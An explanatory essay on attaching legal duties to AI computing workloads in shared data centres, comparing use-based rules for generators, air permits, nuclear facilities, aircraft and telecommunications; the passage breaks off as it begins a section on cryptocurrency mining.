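# Regulating shared computing infrastructure by the workloads it runs

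## How data centres are shared and what a rule can attach to

A data centre is a building that houses many computers, along with the power supply, cooling and network connections they need. Many of the newest ones hold accelerators, which are chips that carry out many calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies buy accelerators mainly for artificial intelligence, but the chips are not limited to that use. The same machines can train a language model, answer chatbot queries and run weather simulations, sometimes within the same hour.

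Sharing makes it hard to regulate only some of the activity in a data centre. A law can apply to a data centre because of what the building is or who owns it, whereas the duties in a use-based rule depend on how someone uses a facility or machine. The relevant unit for a use-based rule is the workload, meaning one computing job or service (a training run, a chatbot, a simulation) considered apart from the machines it runs on. A covered workload is one to which a given rule applies.

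### Chips, servers and the scheduler

Accelerators sit in servers, often eight to a server, next to ordinary processors and memory. A network joins the servers into a cluster. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large shared fleet at the Chinese company Alibaba in which each local switch serves roughly 256 to 512 GPUs. GPUs behind one switch exchange data with 27 per cent more bandwidth than GPUs spread over several. Idle GPUs scattered across a fleet are therefore less useful for large jobs than the same number close together.

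A program called the scheduler decides which job runs where. A user submits a job and specifies how many chips it needs, which type, how much memory, and what priority it has. The scheduler keeps the job in a queue until suitable machines are free, starts it on them, and returns them to the pool when the job ends. It can also interrupt running jobs. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which explains how the AI developer trained its first open model, describes a scheduler that ranks every workload in strict order and stops or moves lower-ranked ones when a higher-ranked one needs their machines.

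A shared facility is a data centre whose machines serve several customers or several kinds of workload, at once or in turn. Its operator has to separate the customers, who are usually called tenants. The simplest way is to give one tenant whole servers for an hour or a month, then give them to another. An operator can also use software to divide one server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system.

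Even a single chip can be divided. A feature of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs splits one chip into as many as seven slices, each with its own cores, memory and cache. *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* (Lipe, Karia and colleagues, 2026) simulates a queue of training and inference jobs sharing these slices on a single chip. One chip could therefore, in principle, run a covered and an uncovered workload at the same time. This may matter little in practice. Li and colleagues found that Alibaba's departments rarely share a GPU, because jobs on the same chip interfere with one another and large generative models fill a chip's memory by themselves. In a fleet like Alibaba's, a regulator could treat the whole chip as the smallest unit and lose very little.

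### Who controls which layer

Customers can rent computing at several depths, and the depth determines who knows what the machines are doing.

Under colocation, the data-centre company supplies space, electricity and cooling, and the customer brings its own servers. The company controls the doors and the power feed but does not ordinarily have access to what runs on the machines. With bare-metal rental, the provider owns the servers and rents them out whole, and the customer installs the operating system and all the software that runs on it. With infrastructure as a service, the provider also runs the virtualisation software, and the customer rents virtual machines on which it runs whatever programs it likes. With a hosted model, the customer only sends prompts and receives outputs, while the provider chooses the model, the software and the chips.

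*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) counts a firm as a compute provider if it gives customers access to hardware and enough freedom to decide what to run on it. This includes infrastructure as a service and some platform services, where the provider also supplies the software tools, but not access to ready-made models. That exclusion makes sense for a rule about training, because a customer who can only send prompts to a fixed model cannot train one. The definition also covers companies that run large data centres for themselves, because otherwise a developer could escape a rule by calling its consumption internal.

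These arrangements can be layered. A company that sells a hosted model may rent virtual machines from a cloud company, which may keep its servers in a colocation hall owned by a third. All three help to answer a single chatbot query, and each could plausibly claim that one of the others is "the operator".

### Training, inference and the arithmetic they share

An AI model consists largely of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is computation that sets or changes those numbers, and it includes fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model. Inference is running the model to produce outputs without changing the parameters.

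Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. This work is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. FLOP measure the size of a job, and some laws use them to set thresholds for training runs. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of a machine. The two are easy to confuse, and a rule meant for big jobs will regulate fast machines instead if its threshold is set in FLOP/s.

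No job runs at a chip's advertised top speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 chips with a peak of 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> together. Utilisation in steady running was 21 per cent, so the cluster delivered about 2.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. In a later stage of training, with very long documents, utilisation fell to 7.7 per cent. Knowing which chips a site holds therefore establishes little more than the maximum computation that could be done there.

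Training and inference use the same arithmetic, so an operator can move an accelerator from one to the other by stopping one program and loading another. But training a large model needs many chips with fast connections between them, and in Alibaba's fleet the servers that ran only training jobs carried the heaviest network traffic. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026), which uses data from the same fleet, reports that a sixteen-GPU job could fit on only 7.5 per cent of the machines. Switching from training to inference is therefore generally easy, but switching back depends on how the owner wired the cluster.

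Some jobs combine training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks (inference), software scores the attempts, and a trainer uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters (training). Reflection's main run of this kind used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, with between 3.9 and 5.4 inference GPUs for every training GPU. Roughly four in five chips were therefore running the model without changing it, though most people would call the whole job a training run. Anyone who drafts a rule about "training" has to decide whether those chips count.

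### What the record of a mixed fleet contains

Li and colleagues published a trace, which is a log of jobs and machine readings. It covers six months, about 14 million jobs and 81 internal departments, in businesses from e-commerce to logistics. The fleet reached 155,410 GPUs by the end of that period. Online inference, which serves live users, made up 54.6 per cent of the workload. Offline inference, such as testing models or generating data in bulk, made up 21.6 per cent, and training made up 19.5 per cent. Interactive development sessions accounted for most of the rest.

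Lawyers will be most interested in how quickly chips move between jobs. Alibaba's departments reserve more capacity than they normally need, to cope with busy hours and failures. At night, when fewer people use a service, a department can mark its tasks as "Standby" in return for a rebate. The system then puts the service to sleep and gives its chips to cheaper, low-priority jobs. When the department wants the chips back, the system signals the low-priority job to stop and kills it if it hasn't shut down within 60 seconds. Eviction takes 13 seconds on average. Using low-priority jobs to fill the gaps raises the share of GPUs allocated to a job from 68 to 93 per cent, so the operator has a strong commercial reason to keep reassigning chips this way.

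Most of those nightly switches are probably from one sort of inference to another, since nearly all offline inference runs at low priority and only 5.9 per cent of training does. But a tenant could use the same mechanism to run fine-tuning on the spare chips. A change of use (a switch between covered and uncovered workloads or customers on the same hardware) would then take less than a minute.

Such a change may hardly show from outside. Meiyi Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, used the trace to reconstruct the fleet's electricity demand, which averaged about 56 megawatts with a typical daily swing of only some 6 per cent. These figures come from a model, not from meter readings. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) explains why a mixed facility might look so flat over a day. In its simulation, calibrated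 on real job and request records, inference takes priority and climbs from midday into the evening, while queued batch jobs, including training, fill the remaining capacity. Total demand stays steadier than either component, although it can still jump within a quarter of an hour.

The Alibaba evidence is limited because it comes from one company whose tenants are its own departments, a more cooperative setting than a cloud shared by rival companies. Its "training" and "inference" labels also rely on information that users supplied about their own jobs. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) similarly used keywords in job records to sort jobs on a university cluster into serving, batch inference and training. This method is good enough for studying energy, but it would be a weak basis for a legal duty because a user could avoid the duty by choosing another word.

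The trace also leaves out the initial training of the very largest models, which usually takes place on dedicated clusters. Reflection's experience suggests that sharing still matters for these runs, which are the ones regulators worry about most. Its cluster was dedicated in the sense that the initial training run had priority, but the company used it for other purposes for 1.7 of the run's 21.9 days. It also kept two of the eighteen servers in each rack as spares and ran less urgent jobs on them until they were needed.

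These chips are also used outside AI. *Usage of GPUs for ALICE Run 3 Offline Reconstruction on the GRID* (2026) reports that ALICE, a particle-physics experiment at CERN, processed detector data in 2026 on NVIDIA A100 GPUs at an American research computing centre. Alibaba's fleet also contains A100s.

### An example with three tenants

Suppose a cloud company owns a cluster of 10,000 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA accelerator, in 1,250 servers of eight chips each. Three tenants share it. On a normal day, one uses 6,000 chips to train a language model, another uses 3,000 to serve a finished model to the public, and a university uses the remaining 1,000 for scientific simulations. At night, the serving tenant gives up 1,000 chips to the training tenant.

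An H100 has a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in AI, so the cluster's peak is about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The cluster is much smaller than the largest sites of 2026, and Reflection used slightly more chips, of a newer type, for one reinforcement-learning run.

A legislator who wants to regulate this cluster can attach a rule to at least six things. The choice affects what happens at night, when the 1,000 chips switch from serving to training.

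| The rule attaches to | Example | When the 1,000 chips change use |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Texas Senate Bill 6, which sets reliability requirements for large electricity users | Nothing changes |
| Chip | American controls on the export of advanced AI chips | Nothing changes, since the chips stay where they are |
| Operator | Laws that oblige compute providers to report child sexual abuse material | Nothing changes |
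| Customer | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers, which the Biden administration sought under Executive Order 14110 of 2023 (since revoked) | Duties change if the new customer is foreign and the old one was not |
| Workload | Reports on foreign customers' training of highly capable models, under the same order | Duties may begin when the training tenant takes over |
| Model | The European Union's AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models | Duties stay with the model's provider, wherever the model runs |

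Rules often combine several of these. Under the American rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips, for example, whether a licence is needed depends on whom a data centre serves, at what volume and, in one exemption, for what task.

Rules about sites and chips are attractive because buildings and hardware are hard to hide and slow to change. An inspector can count 10,000 chips. But such a rule treats the university's simulations exactly like the training run next to them, so legislators must either burden the university with strict duties for a risk it does not create or regulate the training too lightly. A rule about the workload avoids that choice, but it relies on the one item in the table that a tenant can change in seconds and describe however it likes.

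The central question is whether legal duties can change when the workload changes but the hardware does not. In the example, somebody must know that the 1,000 chips have switched to training and how much computation the training run has used in total, including on the other 6,000. Heim and colleagues identify the same two facts, the type of workload and the amount of compute it has used. They argue that compute providers could probably establish both from billing records and basic technical data, most of which they already hold, without reading a customer's code or data. They concede that classification still has to withstand customers who try to evade it.

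## Physical facilities whose legal status changes with their use

Lawmakers have for decades regulated boilers, diesel generators, nuclear plants and aircraft according to how they are used. Under some of the five rules described below, the duties can change several times a day, and under one they depend only on annual totals. The rules also differ in what happens when the owner's records are missing or wrong, which matters a lot for computing.

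### Air permits that cover several modes

Large industrial sites in the United States need an operating permit under Title V of the Clean Air Act. The permit collects the air-pollution requirements that apply to the site. State and local agencies issue most of these permits under programmes that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves.

A permit with a single set of terms is awkward for equipment that has more than one use. Suppose a factory boiler burns natural gas most of the year and oil when gas is scarce, and that burning oil brings stricter limits and more monitoring. If the permit covered only gas, the owner might have to seek a revision before each switch to oil. If it applied the oil requirements all year, the owner would have to run tests that serve no purpose while the boiler burns gas.

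Section 70.6(a)(9) of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets a facility's owner get several operating modes approved in advance. The owner lists in its permit application the modes it reasonably expects to use, which the regulations call alternative operating scenarios. The permitting agency approves them and sets terms for each, which must satisfy every requirement that applies in that mode. The owner can then switch modes without further approval, but it must record the new mode in a log at the site when it makes the change.

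Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, define an alternative operating scenario as one involving a change at a particular emissions unit, such as a boiler, that alters the legal requirements on that unit. The definition dates from EPA's *Operating Permit Programs; Flexible Air Permitting Rule* (2009). It keeps the log short, because a change that leaves the requirements the same does not count as a new scenario. A similar computing rule would not require a cloud company to log a switch between two simulations that the rule doesn't cover.

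Some chemical plants that work in batches must keep a schedule or log of their operating scenarios and update it at each change, according to *What records must I keep*, a reprint of the rule by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. Each scenario must describe the pollution controls in use and the associated monitoring, so an inspector can also tell from the log entry which tests to expect.

The owner of a Title V site writes the log, and regulators check it through the permit's other requirements. The owner must keep monitoring records for at least five years, report at least every six months, and have a responsible official certify compliance once a year. Inspectors can also compare the log with oil deliveries. A missing or false entry violates the permit and exposes the owner to penalties, but it does not automatically subject the boiler to the stricter rules.

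### Emergency generators

Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, so many of their owners already live with a use-based rule, although it concerns exhaust fumes. The rules for older engines are in the eCFR's *Subpart ZZZZ* (2004), and those for newer diesel engines are in the eCFR's *What are my compliance requirements if I am an owner or operator*. Both give an emergency engine lighter duties as long as the owner keeps to these limits:

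- In an emergency, the engine may run for as long as necessary.
- For maintenance checks and readiness tests, it may run for up to 100 hours in a calendar year.
- Up to 50 of those 100 hours may go to other non-emergency running. The owner may not use them to trim its demand at peak times or to earn money by supplying power to the grid, apart from a narrow exception for local grid trouble.

An owner who spends 70 hours on tests therefore has 30 left for anything else.

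If the owner breaks the limits, the engine stops counting as an emergency engine and must meet all the requirements for ordinary ones. This can be expensive, because owners of newer diesel engines generally comply by buying a model certified to the right standard, and a generator certified only for emergency use may need new equipment to meet the ordinary standard. The provision that removes emergency status sets no date for restoring it.

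The main instrument is an hour meter that cannot be reset. The provision that CustomsMobile reprints requires newer diesels to have the meter installed before the engine first starts. Owners of many older engines must also log emergency and non-emergency hours separately, record why each emergency qualified as one, and keep these records for five years. An engine that already meets the ordinary standards, which are stricter, is exempt from both the meter requirement for newer diesels and the logging duty for older engines.

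The meter records how long an engine ran and the owner notes the reason, but regulators have repeatedly changed which reasons count. Judge Randolph (2015) traces the history in *Delaware Department of Natural Resources and Environmental Control v. Environmental Protection Agency*. In 2004 the EPA allowed unlimited emergency running plus 50 other hours a year. In 2008 it barred owners from using those 50 hours to earn income from the grid, because it feared they would run backup engines as small power stations at busy times. In 2010 it added 15 hours a year for "demand response" when a blackout threatened, which let owners draw less power from the grid by running their own generators. In 2013 it raised the 15 hours to 100. Owners could use them once a grid operator had declared the second of three levels of energy emergency, or when voltage or frequency fell at least 5 per cent below standard.

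Delaware, several power companies and an environmental group challenged the 2013 change. The federal appeals court in Washington held that EPA had acted arbitrarily and capriciously, the usual American test for a badly reasoned decision. The court struck down the 100-hour allowance for demand response but kept the provision for unlimited running in true emergencies. According to EPA, the decision took effect on 4 May 2016. The agency removed the invalidated provisions from its regulations in 2022.

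Federal agencies have recently let generators do more to support the grid. In guidance aimed partly at data centres, EPA (2025) announced that certain engines could use their 50 non-emergency hours to supply power. The Department of Energy went further in 2026, when it began issuing emergency orders about backup generators. Its *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) covered four days of extreme heat in July. The order allowed PJM, the grid operator for all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia, to require data centres and other large customers to run their generators as a last resort before the third level of emergency, at which operators cut customers off. Hospitals, emergency call centres and similar sites were exempt.

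EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* classifies generator use under these orders as emergency use, with no limit on hours while the emergency lasts. The orders and the 2013 rule both cover grid conditions between the second and third levels, but their legal basis differs. Each order depends on the Secretary of Energy finding that an emergency exists, and it expires within days. If a generator ran for ten hours in that heatwave, its meter would show ten hours under either legal classification.

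The 2026 orders also changed who receives the record. PJM had one day to send the Department of Energy a list of the generators it had called on. During a similar order in January, Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators* reported that environmental regulators in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, would not necessarily be told of the generators' use.

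Under the regulation, whether an engine loses its emergency status depends on how the owner runs it, so a gap in the log is a separate violation. But an owner without a log would struggle to prove that the hours on the meter were emergency hours.

### India's reprocessing plant at Tarapur

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a bomb. India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2005 it agreed with the United States to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities and to open the civilian ones to safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

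India's Ministry of External Affairs, in *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), explained why it was difficult to separate civilian nuclear facilities from military ones. India's weapons programme grew out of its research on nuclear power and remained part of a larger programme that did not distinguish between the two. The ministry mainly sorted whole facilities. It offered 14 of 22 thermal power reactors for safeguards by 2014. It left out any facility inside a larger strategic site, even one that did no strategic work in normal times, so those facilities were classified by location rather than use.

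India offered to accept safeguards at its Tarapur reprocessing plant after 2010 in "campaign" mode. A campaign is a period in which the plant processes a particular batch of fuel. Safeguards apply during campaigns that process safeguarded fuel, and between those campaigns the plant can process other fuel without them.

Ramachandran, writing in an Indian strategic-studies journal, explains why reprocessing is the hard case. If material moves only from the military side to the civilian side, it raises no concern. At a reprocessing plant, material moves in both directions, so inspectors must be able to show that what came in from the civilian side went back there.

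Inspectors do this with a material balance:

unaccounted-for material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose the tanks and pipes hold 2 kg of plutonium when a campaign begins. Another 100 kg arrives in used fuel, 97 kg leaves in products and waste, and 4 kg remains at the end. The closing stock should be 5 kg, so 1 kg is unaccounted for. A 1 kg gap on 100 kg may be measurement error. The method becomes weaker as plants get larger, because a 1 per cent error on 800 kg is 8 kg, which the IAEA uses as the approximate amount of plutonium from which somebody could make a bomb.

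The operator keeps the accounts, and the IAEA checks them by taking its own measurements and inspecting the plant, but there is no international record to check between campaigns. Changing the plant's use requires physical work, because someone has to empty the equipment or measure what the last batch left behind. The IAEA can investigate any gap the operator cannot explain, and its board can report a country to the United Nations Security Council for breaking its agreement.

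India also kept control of the sorting, which the ministry's document calls "solely an Indian determination". The IAEA circulated the plan at India's request in *Communication datée du 25 juillet 2008* (2008). In the plan, however, India promises safeguards against the withdrawal of safeguarded material from civilian use at any time. Plutonium from a civilian campaign should therefore stay under inspection after inspections of the plant itself have ended.

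### Public and civil aircraft

American law divides aircraft into public and civil. Section 40102 of title 49 of the United States Code lists those that can be public, such as an aircraft that a state government owns and operates, or one it leases exclusively for at least 90 days in a row. Every other aircraft is civil. A civil aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the government body that operates a public aircraft decides for itself whether the aircraft is fit to fly.

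Under section 40125, a government-owned aircraft loses its public status when the operator uses it for commercial purposes or when it carries anyone other than crew and people aboard in connection with a governmental function, such as firefighting, law enforcement or search and rescue. A sheriff's helicopter is a public aircraft while it looks for a lost hiker, but if the sheriff takes friends to a football match in it that afternoon, it is a civil aircraft for that flight, even though the pilot and registration number are the same.

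The evidence of this change is in the operator's flight records and passenger list and, where a government has hired a private company, in the contract. No instrument can detect the change. The statute requires a document in only one situation, when one government flies for another and recovers its costs. Such a flight counts as noncommercial only if the government that needs help certifies to the FAA that there is a significant and imminent threat to life or property and that no private operator is reasonably available. For most other flights, the FAA is likely to discover a problem only later, through an inspection, a complaint or an accident.

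A flight is civil by default, so the civil rules apply if the operator cannot show that it qualified as public. The operator may then have flown without certificates it needed, for which the FAA can impose penalties.

### Research reactors that sell products and services

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues different classes of licence for research reactors and commercial ones. Section 50.21 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers medical and research reactors, along with some older power plants, and section 50.22 covers industrial and commercial reactors. The class matters because the Atomic Energy Act directs the Commission to regulate research reactors no more than safety, security and its other obligations require.

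Research reactors can also make money by producing medical isotopes or irradiating materials for companies. Section 50.22 has long used a cost test. A reactor useful for research counts as commercial if its owner will devote more than 50 per cent of the annual cost of owning and running it to producing goods or energy for sale, or to selling services other than research, education and training. In 2019 Congress added a revenue test to the Act, under which a research licensee may recover up to 75 per cent of its annual costs from such sales, including no more than 50 per cent from energy sales.

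These tests can give different results. For example, a reactor might cost $4 million a year, with its owner spending $2.2 million of that (55 per cent) on making isotopes for sale and earning $2.4 million from them (equal to 60 per cent of the annual cost). The reactor would exceed the cost limit but stay within the revenue limit. The 55 per cent figure also depends on how the owner divides shared expenses, such as guards and maintenance, between isotope work and research.

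A single commercial job does not put a reactor outside its research licence, because the limit applies to the annual share of commercial use. The owner's accounts show that share, and the Commission can examine them when it considers a licence application or inspects the licensee. If a reactor exceeds the limit, its licence does not convert automatically. The owner needs a commercial licence, and until it has one the Commission can impose fines or modify or revoke the existing licence.

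### The five rules compared

| Facility | What changes its status | Who records the change | How regulators check | What happens if the record fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial site with several approved modes | A switch from one mode to another | The owner, in a log at the time of the switch | Regular reports, annual certification, inspections | Permit violation, but no automatic move to the stricter mode |
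| Emergency generator | Running beyond the annual limits or for a forbidden purpose | The owner, with an hour meter and written reasons | Comparison of the log with the meter | Violation, and difficulty proving emergency use. Misuse of the hours turns the engine into an ordinary one |
| Tarapur reprocessing plant, as offered | The start or end of a campaign with safeguarded fuel | The plant operator, in its material accounts | IAEA measurements and inspections | Investigation and possible referral to the Security Council. Outside campaigns, no safeguards |
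| Government aircraft | The purpose of the flight and the people on board | The operator, in flight and contract records | Mostly after the event | Civil rules apply |
| Research reactor | The annual share of commercial cost or revenue | The licensee, in its accounts | Licence review and inspection | Possible breach of the licence. The class does not change by itself |

In all five cases the owner or operator writes the first version of the record, and the regulator has less evidence of its own. The cases differ more in which status applies by default. An aircraft whose status is unclear falls under the stricter rules, while the Tarapur plant is outside safeguards unless a campaign brings it under them. For a computing rule, the choice of default may matter more than the format of the log, because it determines whether an operator gains or loses by keeping poor records.

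### The same rules applied to a shared cluster

The example cluster has 10,000 chips, and each night 1,000 of them switch from serving a finished model to training another one. Suppose the law covers training and the night shift lasts eight hours.

Under the air-permit model, the operator would get approval for both modes in advance and log every switch. The 1,000 chips sit in 125 servers, each of which switches twice a night, so the log would gain 250 entries a day, or about 91,000 a year. The scheduler could write these entries automatically, though there would be too many for a factory manager to record by hand.

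An allowance like the one for generators would work badly here, because it suits a use that is meant to be rare, and night-time training is routine. If each server could train for 100 hours a year before losing its lighter status, the servers would use up the allowance on the thirteenth night. From then on they would count as training machines, just like the 6,000 chips that train all day.

The reactor test would cover more of the cluster. Training takes 152,000 of the cluster's 240,000 chip-hours a day, or 63 per cent, including the night shift. Under a 50 per cent test, the whole cluster would count as a training facility, including the university's 1,000 chips, which are never used for training. The nightly switch would have no legal effect, because training's share would still be 60 per cent without the night shift.

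Campaign mode fits best in theory. The duties would apply only while the training job was on the 1,000 chips, though any duties on the resulting model would continue. The university would be unaffected. But campaign mode also depends more than the other approaches on knowing when a campaign begins.

### Where the comparison breaks down

At Tarapur, the start of a campaign is hard to hide from an inspector on site because fuel arrives in heavy shielded containers and workers have to deal with what is left in the tanks. On a cluster like Alibaba's, switching workloads takes less than a minute, and a visitor in the machine room would see no difference. Whether power draw or network traffic can reveal the change is a separate technical question.

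The physical records in the older cases have limits too. An hour meter cannot show whether a generator ran during a blackout or to sell power to the grid, and radar does not show why a passenger is on board. But the meter does limit how much an owner can misreport. If it reads 40 hours, the owner cannot have sold 300 hours of power.

A data centre can have a similar ceiling, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, but it is far too high to be useful. An emergency engine should be off for nearly all of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a high reading is suspicious in itself. But accelerators are expensive, and their owners try to keep them busy. A server that has run for 8,000 hours would have the same total whether it spent all of them serving chatbot users or training a model.

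Material accounting has a different weakness when applied to AI models. Stealing plutonium leaves a shortage in the books, but copying a model leaves the original in place. An inspector could perhaps reconcile the computation a cluster performed with the jobs its operator declared, but this would not show where the finished model had gone. Copying also makes late detection more serious. A regulator who finds an illegal generator run in the annual log can still fine the owner and restrict the engine, whereas a model trained in breach of a rule may by then be running on machines in several countries.

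The older rules also mostly assume that a machine does one thing at a time. A helicopter makes one flight at a time, and a single ineligible passenger changes the legal status of the whole flight. If a computing rule treated a whole building that way, one small training job would put every tenant under the strictest duties. A rule applied to each server would avoid this, but it would require many more records and depend on facts that the building's owner may not have.

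The treatment of generators that already meet the ordinary standards may transfer better to computing. A computing rule could let an operator permanently accept the strict duties for a group of servers and skip the logging. A company that trains models all year would probably choose this. Operators that wanted lighter duties for some machines would have to keep records, and any server-hours they could not account for would count as covered. This would burden a university that keeps careless records, so the rule might need to allow for small gaps.

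A strict default gives operators a reason to keep complete logs, but it doesn't stop them from labelling entries falsely. Under the generator rules, the hour meter is a partial defence against false labels. Regulators of communications services and cryptocurrency mining, where the regulated activity is itself electronic, have had to look for other evidence.

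## Communications and computing rules that depend on use

In the 1960s, American telephone companies began to install computers to route calls and messages. They could sell the computers' spare capacity to businesses that wanted records sorted or payrolls calculated. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated telephone service closely, including its prices, but it did not regulate data processing. In 1966 it began to study what to do about companies that offered both, sometimes on the same computer.

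That study and two later ones, known as the Computer Inquiries, are probably the closest precedent for a use-based rule about shared computing. The FCC's first attempt to separate the two activities lasted nine years. Its second, in 1980, is still part of American law, although lawyers have argued for more than twenty years about how it applies to the internet.

### Hybrid services

Telephone companies are common carriers, which means they must serve everyone on the same published terms. The FCC worried that a carrier could charge the cost of its computers to telephone customers and then undercut independent data-processing firms. In its 1970 notice *Interdependence of Computer and Communication Services and Facilities*, the FCC proposed that carriers sell data processing only through separate companies. The Bell System, AT&T's group of telephone companies, could not sell data processing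 at all.

The final decision of March 1971 kept the requirement for separate companies, so the FCC had to define which services belonged in them. Message switching meant sending messages by computer without altering their content. Data processing meant operations such as storing, sorting and calculating. A service that combined the two was a "hybrid service". The FCC left the whole service unregulated if the message switching was incidental to the data processing, and regulated it all as communications if the processing was incidental.

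Suppose an airline rented a service that kept a list of free seats and also passed messages between ticket offices. The service would count as data processing if the airline mostly checked seats and as communications if it mostly sent messages, even with the same computer and program. The FCC planned to settle doubtful cases one by one.

Several telephone companies challenged the rules in *GTE Service Corporation and GTE Data Services Incorporated*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1973. The court upheld the requirement for separate companies. But it struck down provisions that restricted the data-processing companies, such as a ban on using the parent carrier's name, because the FCC had no authority over the data-processing market. An agency that regulates one use of a machine may therefore have little power over the other, even when it needs information about both.

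By the mid-1970s, processors had become cheap enough to put in terminals and throughout the network. AT&T applied to offer a terminal called the Dataspeed 40/4, which could store and edit data before sending it. The FCC's staff rejected the application because they considered the terminal a data-processing device, and the commissioners then overruled them. Companies could hardly predict how the FCC would classify a new product when its staff and commissioners disagreed about this one.

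History of Computer Communications, an online history of the industry, explains that AT&T wanted to enter data-processing markets and disliked the proposed separate affiliates. The definition of a hybrid service therefore affected which businesses AT&T could enter. In August 1976 the FCC opened a second inquiry.

### Basic and enhanced services

*The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) describes how the FCC changed what it classified. In the first inquiry, the FCC tried to separate computers that ran the network from computers at the ends of the line. In the second, it classified the services that companies sold.

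Under the 1980 decision, a basic service offers transmission capacity for moving information. An enhanced service uses computer processing to do at least one of the following:

- act on the format, content, code, protocol or similar aspects of the customer's information
- give the customer additional, different or restructured information
- let the customer interact with stored information.

Common-carrier regulation continued to apply to basic services but not to enhanced services. An ordinary phone call is a basic service, while voicemail is enhanced because the caller leaves a recording that the customer later retrieves.

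A carrier could now use as many computers as it liked inside a basic service, and nobody had to estimate how much of the service was processing. A packet network, for example, cuts a message into pieces, sends them by different routes and puts them back together. This takes a lot of computing, but the service is basic because the message arrives unchanged.

The FCC also required carriers that owned transmission lines and sold both basic and enhanced services to offer the basic service separately, on the same terms that their own enhanced services received. AT&T still had to keep its enhanced services in a separate company. In its third inquiry, in the 1980s, the FCC kept the two categories but began to replace the separate-company requirement with accounting and access rules.

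Some services were still hard to classify. Protocol conversion, which lets two kinds of equipment communicate, changes the form of a message without changing its meaning. In the 1990s AT&T sold a data service called frame relay together with protocol conversion and argued that the conversion made the whole package an enhanced service. The FCC disagreed in 1995 and required carriers with their own lines to file tariffs for the underlying basic frame relay service. Otherwise a carrier could have escaped regulation by adding a small amount of processing to every product.

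Congress wrote similar categories into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which distinguishes "telecommunications services" from "information services". Broadband internet access has been hard to classify ever since. It moves data unchanged, but providers usually sell it with functions such as looking up web addresses and storing copies of popular pages. The FCC treated cable broadband as an information service in 2002, reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that decision in 2017, and restored it in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that broadband was an information service.

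The parties mostly agreed on the engineering facts but disagreed about whether a customer buys one combined product or a transmission service with some extras. A computing rule could run into the same problem if a company sold model hosting and fine-tuning as one product.

### A carrier for some purposes

Under American communications law, when a company sells both regulated and unregulated services, the regulated part has mostly not determined the legal status of the whole company.

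In *NARUC v. FCC* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that a company can be a common carrier for some of its activities but not others. Cable television companies had begun to lease channels for two-way signals other than video. The FCC wanted to stop states from regulating these services, and the national association of state utility regulators brought the case. The court looked at whether a company offered a particular service to all comers and let customers send messages of their own choosing. The two-way services met this test, so a cable company could be a common carrier for them without becoming one for its television programmes.

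The principle is now in section 153(51) of title 47 of the United States Code, which treats a telecommunications carrier as a common carrier "only to the extent that it is engaged in providing telecommunications services". This also limits regulators. In 2014 the same court struck down FCC rules that barred broadband providers from blocking websites or discriminating between them, because the rules imposed common-carrier duties on a service the agency then classified as an information service.

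The main test of the opposite approach was *FTC v. AT&T Mobility* (2018). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sued AT&T in 2014 for slowing the connections of customers who had paid for unlimited mobile data. The FTC has no authority over common carriers regulated under other statutes. AT&T argued that selling telephone calls made it a common carrier, so the FTC could not sue it over anything.

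A three-judge panel agreed in 2016. According to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Decision Provides Critical Win to FTC*, both agencies thought the ruling could leave many actions by telecommunications companies without a regulator. A company could perhaps have put its other products outside the FTC's authority by buying a small telephone business.

A larger panel of the same court reversed the decision, holding that the exemption covers a company only while it provides common-carrier services. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rescues FTC Authority Over Common Carriers’ Non-Carrier Services* (2018), the judges relied partly on earlier rulings that a company can be a carrier for some purposes but not others.

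The FCC reclassified mobile data as a common-carrier service after the FTC sued. According to Justia's summary of *FTC v. AT&T Mobility, LLC* (2018), the court held that the reclassification did not take away the FTC's jurisdiction over the case. The conduct kept the legal status it had when it took place. A computing rule would need the same principle, because otherwise a tenant could try to erase a breach by changing the workload afterwards.

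This approach works well when each service has its own name and price, as calls and mobile data did. It helps less when a customer rents a machine and privately decides what to run on it, because the seller's price list shows only the rental.

### Cryptocurrency mining in New York and British Columbia

Several governments already have rules based on a particular computing workload, cryptocurrency mining. Mining computers carry out cryptographic calculations to add transactions to a blockchain, a shared record held on many machines. In Bitcoin's method, called proof of work, miners compete by making enormous numbers of guesses. The winner receives new coins and fees, so miners look for cheap electricity and run their machines almost constantly.

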